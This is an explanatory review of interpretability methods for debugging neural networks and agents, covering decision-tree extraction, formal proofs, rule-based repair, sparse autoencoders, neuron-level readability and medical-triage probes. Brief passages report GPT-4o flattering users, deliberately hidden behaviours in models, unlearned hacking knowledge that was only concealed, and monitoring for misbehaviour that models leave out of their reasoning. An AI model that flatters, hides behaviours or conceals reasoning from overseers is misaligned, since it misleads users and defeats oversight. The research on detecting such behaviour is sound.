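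The ball moves in straight lines, and each path through the tree is a list of simple comparisons, such as whether the ball is left of a certain point. The researchers could therefore write the whole game as a set of linear conditions. They added the conditions that the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and fails to bounce back within a fixed number of steps, then gave the full set to Z3, a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. If Z3 finds that these conditions can't all hold, the tree never loses.

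Z3 found that the tree could lose. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers examined this case and found a region where the tree took a clearly bad action. They tried two repairs. One added a question at the top of the tree to select a safer action in that region, and the other made the paddle slightly longer. With either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

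This is a complete debugging cycle, and its last step is stronger than in any of the earlier cases because the proof covers every allowed starting state. But the copying introduced this fault, which the original network didn't have. The researchers couldn't say whether the original had other faults, because they had no practical way to run the same proof on it. The proof also required exact equations for the game, which they didn't have for Atari Pong.

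"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" (2018) calculated how far the inputs to a decision tree playing Atari Pong could change before the tree chose a different action. This took under three seconds per state. For a network with the same inputs, a leading verification program of the time took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and reached a one-hour limit on the fifth. Programs that verify networks have improved since then.

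### Correcting a policy with its own rules

A developer can also keep the network and use rules to correct it. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel et al., 2025) presents a three-step method called LEGIBLE.

The method begins by recording 600 episodes of play and extracting rules that describe what the policy usually does or avoids. One rule from a Pac-Man agent is "don't go north if there is a wall to the north". The rules cover only part of the policy, but each must be right at least 90% of the time.

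LEGIBLE then extends each rule to similar situations, using symmetries that a person supplies. Rotating the Pac-Man rule gives versions for other directions, such as "don't go east if there is a wall to the east". In the driving tasks, a rule about changing to the left lane gives one about changing to the right, and a rule about one nearby car gives rules about the others.

Finally, the agent plays with each extended set of rules. The program blocks forbidden actions and imposes required ones, and otherwise the network chooses. If the reward rises significantly, the policy had learned something useful in one situation without applying it in similar ones. For some directions, the Pac-Man agents had learned to avoid walls only when irrelevant conditions also held. The program combines the sets of rules that help, without changing the network's weights.

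| Task | Original policy | Trained twice as long | Original policy with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway-fast | 48.1 | 74.3 | 193.8 |
| Highway | 41.7 | 68.9 | 110.4 |
| Roundabout | 361.0 | 499.0 | 777.2 |
| Merging | 23.8 | 25.6 | 28.7 |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Pac-Man, full-size level | 1590.5 | 1552.4 | 2013.6 |

Tappler and colleagues report a largest improvement of 273%, on highway-fast, though the averages in the table give about 303%. By either figure, the rules helped far more than doubling the training did. Rachum and colleagues cite LEGIBLE as evidence that developers can already use explanations to diagnose and repair agents.

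The evidence that the explanations caused the improvement is weaker. As a control, the researchers generated random rules with the same typical lengths and values as the extracted ones. On highway-fast, 20% of the random rule sets raised the reward significantly, compared with 12% of LEGIBLE's. Random rules also did better on the highway and merging tasks, and worse on most of the others. The researchers did not combine the best random rules into a corrected policy, so it's unclear how much of the 273% a search over random rules could have achieved.

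The Pac-Man repair is easier to understand, but a simpler method might have worked there too. A developer who knows that walking into walls is pointless could block those moves with a line of code. Since someone has to supply the symmetries anyway, that person could use them to add rotated or mirrored examples to the training data. Tappler and colleagues did not test these alternatives.

### Rudin's argument for readable models

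VIPER and LEGIBLE both start from a network, but the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for many important decisions developers should build a readable model instead of training a network. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that explaining unreadable models tends to perpetuate bad practice. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes Rudin's proposed rule that nobody should use an unreadable model for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no readable model is about as accurate.

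The statistician Leo Breiman observed that many datasets have a large number of very different models that predict about equally well, known as the Rashomon set. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) uses this observation to counter the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. Breiman himself argued in 2001 that accuracy and simplicity generally conflict.

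Noise in the data makes the set of equally good models large. Suppose that 70% of loan applicants with identical records repay their loans. No model, however complex, can predict their behaviour with more than 70% accuracy. If a bank tests models on 1,000 such applicants, luck alone shifts the measured accuracy by about 1.4 percentage points, so the bank can't reliably identify a slightly better model. Many models then count as equally good. If there are enough of them, some are probably simple, because a simple function can often closely approximate a complicated one.

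Rudin states that the last step depends on how well simple functions can approximate the good complicated ones. Even if a simple, accurate model exists, someone still has to find it. Rudin thinks Breiman saw a conflict between simplicity and accuracy partly because the simple models of the time were straight-line formulas and trees built by CART, which chooses one question at a time and never looks for the best tree overall. Programs can now find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes, even for large datasets. VIPER still uses CART, which may be one reason its trees are larger than they need to be.

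Rudin's favourite example is a project to predict fires and explosions under New York's manholes, using records that went back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than a simple formula. The power company's engineers could read the formula, and their comments helped the team correct the data, which made the formula more accurate. In an August 2026 interview with Scallan (*On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, 2026), Rudin still held that simple models perform as well as complex ones in many problems with noisy data, such as loans, criminal risk and much of healthcare. Rudin also described proofs of this under very general conditions.

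### Images, language and hard control

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument mainly to noisy data in tables, a narrower scope than the slogan suggests. Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate image recognition and language, and attributes this to the lack of noise in those areas. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so added complexity can keep improving an image model, whereas noise in loan data prevents the same gains.

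The gap between deep networks and models people can read is especially clear in language. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that in October 2026 an internal Claude model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about the limits of computation. No model that a person could read in full comes close to this.

Some control policies are easier to turn into readable rules than others. In many states several actions are almost equally good, so many policies work well and some may be simple, much as in Rudin's argument. This would explain why one question is enough to balance a pole. In a 2018 comparison on the half-cheetah, VIPER's tree came within about 4% of the network's score but had 9,757 nodes, and walking robots and dexterous hands are harder still. Like the SCoBots, the Atari Pong tree depended on other software to turn the screen into positions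 and speeds, and reading the tree would not explain that software's mistakes.

Two compromises are concept bottlenecks, as in SCoBots, and weight-sparse language models, which are trained so that most of their weights are zero.

### Which explanations a computer can find quickly

People usually judge by appearance when they say that decision trees are easier to explain than networks. Barceló, Monet and colleagues made this claim precise in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020). They studied how the time needed to answer certain questions about a model with yes-or-no inputs and outputs grows with the model's size.

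Finding the smallest number of inputs that must change to get a different answer is easier with a decision tree than with a network. A rejected loan applicant might want to know this number, and Elashkin and Grumberg's minimal counterfactuals answer a similar question about agents. For a tree, a program can look at every leaf with a different answer, count the tests on the path to that leaf that the current input fails, and take the lowest count. A tree with 769 nodes has only 385 leaves. For a network with 100 inputs, there are about 79 million ways to choose up to five inputs to change, and about 10³⁰ ways to choose any number.

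| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that alters the answer? | P | P | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the answer? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the missing inputs give "yes"? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A problem is in P if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which usually makes it manageable. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most researchers believe that no fast algorithm solves every case. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder, because even checking a proposed solution can be difficult. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions and are also probably harder than NP-complete ones.

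Every question in the table is at least as hard to answer for the network as for the tree or the linear model, while the tree and the linear model are each easier than the other on one question. Even for a tree, finding the shortest complete reason for a decision is NP-complete, so a readable model doesn't make every explanation easy to find. Barceló and colleagues also proved that, under a less familiar assumption about complexity classes, one of these questions is harder for deeper networks, for example for those with 36 layers than for those with 6.

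These results concern the worst cases, and questions about a trained network may be easier to answer. They also measure time relative to the size of the model, which favours trees, because a tree can be much larger than a network that does the same task. With 20 hidden neurons, an extended version of the "exactly one" network can report whether an odd number of 20 inputs are on. A tree needs more than a million leaves to do this, because it must check every input before it can answer.

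Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard it is to find circuits, which are subsets of a network's neurons that produce some behaviour. Deciding whether a network has a circuit of a given size that reproduces its output is NP-complete for one input and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for all inputs at once. Finding circuits remains hard even when the network is shallow or when an approximately smallest circuit is acceptable.

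A computer can answer some useful questions quickly, however. It can find neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another. It can also find a circuit that works on one input and contains at least one neuron it needs, though the circuit may include many it doesn't need. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains why the popular method of removing one component at a time gives interesting results but doesn't reliably find the smallest circuit.

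An example adapted from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, shows how that method can keep components a circuit doesn't need. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 when an odd number of its three components are on. One component carries the input x2 and the other two both carry x1. The two copies cancel out, so the output is always x2. Removing either copy alone breaks the circuit, so the method keeps both, but removing both at once leaves a correct one-component circuit. Hadad and colleagues offer slower algorithms that can prove a circuit agrees with the full network on every input within small regions around chosen examples. On standard vision models from verification research, circuits that other methods had tested only on samples failed after tiny changes to the input.

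### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions on n yes-or-no variables can all hold at once, where each condition involves three variables. The hypothesis (ETH) held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. The algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in October 2026 need fewer.

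None of the results in the table assumes ETH. Calling a problem NP-complete only compares its difficulty with that of other problems. Concluding that it has no fast algorithm also requires P ≠ NP or a similar assumption, which the refutation does not disprove. The main texts of Barceló and colleagues and of Adolfi and colleagues don't mention ETH.

The refutation of ETH has one indirect effect. To show that shallow networks are still hard, Adolfi and colleagues proved that questions about them are at least as hard as finding k points in a graph that are all connected to one another. ETH implied that no algorithm for that problem could do much better than trying every group of k points. This lower bound has now lost its support, but it could still be true, as the theorist Lance Fortnow points out in his Computational Complexity blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

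The new algorithms won't speed up explanations in practice. Developers could translate some of the NP-complete questions into problems like 3-SAT, but Fortnow notes that the advantage disappears when a translation adds too many variables. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* calculates that OpenAI's algorithm still tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input.

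### How large a readable tree can be

A computer may take only a second to answer a question about a tree that is too long for anyone to want to read. Rudin counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. By this rule of thumb, VIPER's toy Pong tree is simple, but its Atari Pong and half-cheetah trees are not. Printed with one node per line and 50 lines per page, the toy Pong tree takes less than a page, the Atari Pong tree about 15 pages and the half-cheetah tree about 195.

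A single decision is much easier to follow than the whole tree. Bastani and colleagues limited their Atari Pong trees to 16 levels, so a person can get a local explanation of any one move by tracing it through at most 16 questions. To learn how the tree plays in general, the reader would have to compare hundreds of paths and notice which ones amount to the same tactic, which is close to the problem the tree was supposed to solve.

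How easily a person can understand a tree depends on its inputs as well as its number of nodes. A player can easily understand a test of whether the ball is above the paddle. A test on the rate of change of the paddle's acceleration, which is one of the inputs to the Atari Pong tree, is hard to picture even in a small tree. Size and obscure inputs are much less of a problem for an automatic checker, so a tree of several hundred nodes can be worth having for what a computer can prove about it, even if no person ever reads all of it.

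## Whether a single neuron has a single meaning

One neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, responded strongly both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. This finding discouraged early researchers, who had hoped to read networks neuron by neuron, much as a person can follow a decision tree because each question in it has one fixed meaning.

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. In one network, for example, a neuron responds to both cats and cars. This makes debugging harder, because a developer can't tell from the neuron's activity which of the two the network has detected, and switching it off might damage the recognition of both. Some neurons in the same network are much easier to interpret. *Curve Detectors* describes a family of them that respond to curves and have no meaningful second function.

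### Three features in two activations

Superposition is the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things. A network that needs more features than it has neurons stores each feature as a pattern across several neurons and lets the patterns overlap. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which is an observation, from superposition, which is a proposed cause. Polysemanticity could also have other causes. For example, one commenter on the post imagines a neuron that tracks entropy, a measure of disorder in physics. It would respond both when a system gets warmer and when two gases mix, so it would look polysemantic to anyone who lacked the concept.

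Suppose that a network has to store three features, A, B and C, in two activations. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network adds up the directions of whichever features are present. A later layer reads a feature back by multiplying each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction and adding the results.

| Features present | The two activations | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
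|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, a ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, so all three readings are exactly right. When A and B occur together, they interfere, and each reads at half its true strength. When all three occur together, they cancel out.

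This arrangement is worthwhile only if the features are rare. If each of the three is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in about 0.7% of inputs, compared with 50% if each is present half the time. The first neuron's activation changes with all three features, so someone who studied that neuron alone would find no single meaning.

### Separating the features with a second network

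If a network does store its features this way, a developer has to separate them before reading them. The main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It takes a list of activations x and computes

f = ReLU(W·x + b)

x̂ = D·f + c

Here f contains the strengths of the features in a dictionary, which is usually much longer than x. Each column of D is one feature's direction, and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x from those directions. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise

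loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ fᵢ

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The columns of D keep a fixed length because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking f and enlarging D.

In the example, suppose the dictionary contains A, B and C, and λ is 0.1. Feature A alone is then enough to reconstruct the activations (1, 0). At strength 1, the loss is 0 + 0.1 = 0.1. At strength 0.95, it is 0.0025 + 0.095 = 0.0975, so training makes the feature slightly too weak.

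A more serious problem appears if A and B often occur together and the dictionary has room for a fourth entry. Rebuilding (0.5, 0.87) from A and B adds 0.2 to the loss, because both have strength 1. A new entry in the direction (0.5, 0.87) adds only 0.1. A merged feature, "A with B", therefore gives a lower loss even if the network stores and uses the two separately. The loss measures how briefly a dictionary describes the activations, and the shortest description may not match how the network computes.

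Early results were encouraging. In 2023, Anthropic separated features in a small language model and wrote in *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science". *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders split some of that network's polysemantic neurons into features with clearer meanings.

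But the rebuilt activations were poor substitutes for the originals. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated the effect of putting an autoencoder's output back into a language model's residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. The model typically became as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate was an extrapolation, but it covered only one autoencoder at one layer, and tracing a computation through the model requires several. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists sparse autoencoders among the methods that produce plausible explanations of random networks.

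### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported testing sparse autoencoders on a practical task, recognising user requests with harmful intent. For comparison, the team trained an ordinary linear probe on the same model's activations. The probe worked almost perfectly, even on requests unlike those it had trained on.

A classifier that could use only one autoencoder feature couldn't fit its training examples. With about 20 features, it could fit them, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar requests. Autoencoders trained specially on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

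The task suited the probe because the team knew what it was looking for and had labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so it might still help a developer who doesn't know what is wrong. But once the developer has identified the fault, the probe, which is simpler, seems better.

By the end of 2025, the team was calling its new approach pragmatic interpretability. Its researchers start with a concrete safety problem and no longer aim to understand the whole network. They try the simplest method first and measure their progress on a task that stands in for the problem.

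The case of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that began to flatter users excessively in 2025, supports this change of priorities. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) points out that people noticed the problem in the model's behaviour and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody identified a responsible neuron or feature. Potts still favours long-term investment in interpretability, partly because behavioural tests may stop working as the stakes rise.

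Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had long aimed to decompose models fully into understandable parts, but now concentrated on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. This work includes investigating why models misbehaved and watching for misbehaviour that the models don't mention in their written reasoning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced one of the team's newer tools, the natural language autoencoder, to describe activations in words.

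### Training models with few connections

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal statement by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the goal of full understanding by comparison with debugging. A programmer who investigates a bug with print statements gets a little information from each one and may form a misleading picture. A debugger shows the program's internal state and quickly exposes wrong assumptions. The essay also argues that a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning, especially in future models very different from today's.

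The essay's main evidence comes from sparse-weight language models, which are trained with most of their weights held at zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. In 2022, researchers explaining one simple behaviour of an ordinary language model needed more than two dozen attention heads, the parts that move information between words. Each head had 64 channels, so the explanation involved over 1,500 channels. In sparse-weight models, the OpenAI team explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

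These explanations were tested by replacing everything outside the chosen parts with its average value over the general training text. The behaviour persisted, which is good evidence that the few remaining parts are enough to produce it.

These models are trained from scratch, so a developer can't use them to find a fault in an existing model, although the essay suggests ways to link the new models to existing ones. Neurons picked at random from a sparse-weight model are also much less readable than those in the selected circuits. The next goal is a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, a language model from 2018. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding that the team can devise.

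One reader objects in a comment on the essay that no person could hold all the detail in a large model. Answering even one narrow question requires ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the network. This is difficult because, for example, networks can partly compensate when a researcher removes a component. If researchers settle for explanations that are only more reliable than those from other methods, the reader sees little difference between this approach and the pragmatic programme.

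### Cammarata's new reading of the old evidence

Both programmes assumed that ordinary neurons were mostly unreadable. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped establish that view at OpenAI and now works at the AI company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was a mistake. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis based on months of studying image and language models.

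In the new reading, the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. The Chinese technology site Leiphone, in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, lists other things that activate it, including the pointed face of a fox and the spreading jets of a fireboat. Round things, such as balls and wheels, suppress it. Researchers had misread the neuron partly because they used a technique that adjusts an image until it strongly activates a neuron. InceptionV1's training photographs contain so many cats and dogs that the technique added fur and whiskers even when a shape alone would activate the neuron.

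The original evidence for superposition was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. If those neurons were storing the car feature, some later neuron should recover it from their combination, but Cammarata found no neuron that does. Leiphone describes a reinterpretation in which the supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides, as both cars and dogs do in many photographs. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit like the original one.

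Cammarata tested superposition more directly by cutting a layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. If networks combine unrelated features when they have too few neurons, these ten should have been uninterpretable mixtures. According to Leiphone, all ten were interpretable but covered broader categories. For instance, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

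This is good evidence about that layer. But curves at neighbouring angles obviously belong to a common category, and it's harder to see what a language model could merge if it had to store thousands of unrelated facts in too few neurons.

The last layer of InceptionV1 was hard to interpret, and retraining the original design still gives messy deep layers. Cammarata attributes this to faults in the design. With later improvements, and the same training data and model size, 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret. This is of limited help to someone who has to debug an old network.

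Cammarata explains most of the remaining odd combinations as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained model might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated meanings.

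The figures for language models have changed a lot. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write short explanations of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an early language model. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that only 5,203 of these explanations, or 1.7%, accounted for more than half of the variation in their neuron's activation. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, now estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

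A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. Neurons in models like Qwen3 multiply a "gate" value by an "up" value, so their activations can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Cammarata counts the two signs separately, which makes the claim weaker than "90% of neurons have one meaning".

### Predicting a neuron from its description

Two sets of experiments in November 2026 gave the hypothesis firmer support. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, asked three questions about Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many groups of neurons.

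| Question | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do a few strong activations do most of the work? | Set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero | The model's loss rose by 2.9% |
| Does a neuron have few roles? | Trace which neurons drive it and which use its output, then group similar cases | Most neurons had one role, or one that clearly dominated |
| Can a short description predict it? | Give a language model only the description and ask when the neuron activates | 95% accuracy at telling activating passages from random text |

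The comparison with random text is easy to pass. If a neuron detects Colorado, almost any random passage is obviously different, but a passage about Utah would be harder to distinguish. Tigges and colleagues also used the descriptions to simulate activations token by token. Switching a neuron off makes the model's predictions worse, and substituting the simulated values undid 73% of the recoverable damage for strong activations. This test is more demanding because the rest of the model has to be able to use the values simulated from the description.

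The most convincing test used the descriptions to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Descriptions that only summarised old examples would probably not have made this possible.

Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic, including a Colorado neuron with a rare second role for tornadoes. A developer might care more about the rare role, since an occasional fault could easily depend on it.

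### What a neuron contributes

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines neurons' outputs. Each neuron multiplies its activation by one fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap used a tool called the J-lens to translate these vectors into words that the neuron makes more likely, and checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

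One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases its output is the word "John". The neuron looks clearly polysemantic if judged only by its inputs, and the automatic description of those inputs doesn't mention the name.

In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The neurons' outputs also kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make the model get one fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented something related to that fact.

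These results agree with earlier work by a different group. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers can describe a model's computations about as compactly with its own neurons as with a sparse autoencoder's features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text and to steer a model. They chose the neurons by their descriptions, typical inputs and outputs, without further training. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples, much as in Google DeepMind's comparison. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods.

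Shone and Dunlap's most useful result for debugging comes from comparing a model before and after further training. Checking which neurons had changed could help an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in the model. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the training methods seemed to have hidden the knowledge without removing it, so a developer who tested only the models' answers would have wrongly concluded that it was gone.

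### What counts as one job

Cammarata's 90% figure depends on whether weak activations count. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It has one meaning if only strong activations count, but several related meanings if weak ones are included. Cammarata says so in a footnote and treats the figure as a rough guide, included because early readers wanted a number.

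Other researchers see this differently. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, still described polysemantic neurons as widespread in language models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026).

Tigges and colleagues have shown that the loss rises little without weak activations, which makes ignoring them easier to justify. But the loss is averaged over a lot of text, so a rare failure could depend on weak activations and hardly affect the loss. A small rise in loss can also hide a large drop in ability, as Bushnaq warned about sparse autoencoders, though Tigges and colleagues describe the effect on the model's capabilities as modest.

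The choice of text matters too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that explanations should be judged by how well they work on unfamiliar inputs, and suggests testing them on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Developers find many faults on such inputs.

### More neurons in larger models

Another objection is that even if the neurons are readable, a person might have to read too many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the pruning test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons it had to keep on each token for each model's loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

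| Model family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

As the models grew, they needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose about 20-fold. Whether larger models look easier or harder to read therefore depends on whether we report the share or the count. The count seems more relevant to someone tracing a single wrong answer, although many of those neurons probably do routine work unrelated to the mistake.

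According to the same study, it is unclear how far the result for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B generalises. Tigges and colleagues left one group of neurons untouched, and that group processes every token. With it included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, not 7.8%. Part of the result's tidiness may also come from the router. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the experts' neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens, but the study does not yet include this test for the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

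Jacob Hilton, who worked on the CoinRun agent and the tiny networks of *AlgZoo*, estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports this estimate alongside other reactions. Potts called the essay little more than a hunch, and Nanda found the work interesting but not a major change to the overall picture. Both were reacting to the October essay. The November experiments came later, and they make "hunch" too harsh a word for the claim about individual neurons.

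### Finding a fault among readable neurons

If Cammarata is right, a developer can investigate a faulty model without first training a sparse autoencoder or wondering whether a strange feature comes from the autoencoder instead of the model. The developer can look up the neurons that were active when the model made its mistake, switch off the suspicious ones and see whether the mistake disappears. Public resources for this are growing. In November 2026, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced a collection of 8.6 million neurons from nine models.

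If superposition is common, switching off a neuron based on its description is risky. The description would cover only some of the neuron's uses, and switching it off could damage abilities that the developer didn't think to test. The developer would instead have to use a probe or an autoencoder to find a direction across many neurons, and apply the repair to that direction. The two views still differ less in practice than they seem to, because under either one the developer has to test the repair on a wide range of other inputs.

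Neurons are also only one part of a language model. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, predicts that no single tool will replace the others and that attention and the residual stream will need their own methods. Cammarata leaves open how much combinations of neurons matter.

The two hidden neurons in the "exactly one" network from the beginning have clear meanings: one counts the inputs that are on, and the other detects when both are on. The faulty version has an output weight of −1 instead of −2, but its neurons respond to the same inputs as before, so descriptions of when they activate would be identical for both networks. Shone and Dunlap's method would detect the change because it is based on what a neuron contributes. The developer would still have to work out, from how the two neurons combine, that the weight should be −2.

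## Medical triage errors that steering could not correct

Researchers can sometimes read information from a model's activations without being able to use it to correct the model's mistakes. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on medical triage, the task of deciding which patients need urgent attention, using 400 short messages about patients. A physician wrote 200 of the messages, and 132 of these described a hazard, such as a drug interaction or a severe allergic reaction. The other 200 were real messages from Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and 12 of these described a hazard. Three physicians judged each case independently and settled disagreements by consensus.

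The main model was Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a general-purpose language model with about 7 billion parameters. It was prompted to assess each message for hazards and recommend an action. It caught 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and raised false alarms on 40 of the 256 harmless cases. Yet a linear probe on one layer's activations separated hazards from harmless cases almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98. Basu and colleagues describe this as a 53-percentage-point gap between the information the model encodes and its output.

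### Why 0.98 and 45% are not comparable

AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen hazard a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The 45% is the model's sensitivity, which is the share of hazards it catches. Sensitivity depends on how readily the model flags cases as hazards.

Subtracting a sensitivity from an AUROC gives a number with no clear meaning. For example, suppose a classifier scores three hazards at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three harmless cases at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Its AUROC is 1, because every hazard ranks above every harmless case. But if it flags only scores above 0.7, it catches one of the three hazards, so its sensitivity is 33%.

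Accuracy is a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96% of the cases correctly, and the model answered 281 of the 400 correctly, or 70%. The gap is still wide, but the probe was trained on the physicians' labels for most of these cases and tested on the rest, whereas the model had only its prompt.

The way Basu and colleagues assembled the cases may also have raised the probe's score. The physician wrote 92% of the hazards but only 27% of the harmless messages, so a classifier that only identified each message's author would have an AUROC of 0.83. The probe scored 0.96 even on the earliest layer, where the model has done little processing, so much of the difference between hazards and harmless messages was probably detectable from their wording.

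The model's measured sensitivity of 45% is also too low. A program counted a hazard as caught if the answer contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". But according to the prompt, a care coordinator had shared the message, so the model often wrote about the patient in the third person, and the program missed advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". When Basu and colleagues improved the list of phrases, sensitivity rose to 73%. By that count, the model had caught about 40 of the 79 hazards originally scored as missed.

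### Four interventions and their controls

Basu and colleagues tried four ways to correct the errors by changing the model's activations while it ran, without changing its weights. They scored the results using the original list of phrases.

| Intervention | Misses fixed | Correct detections broken | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
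| Hazard features from an autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Random features from the autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
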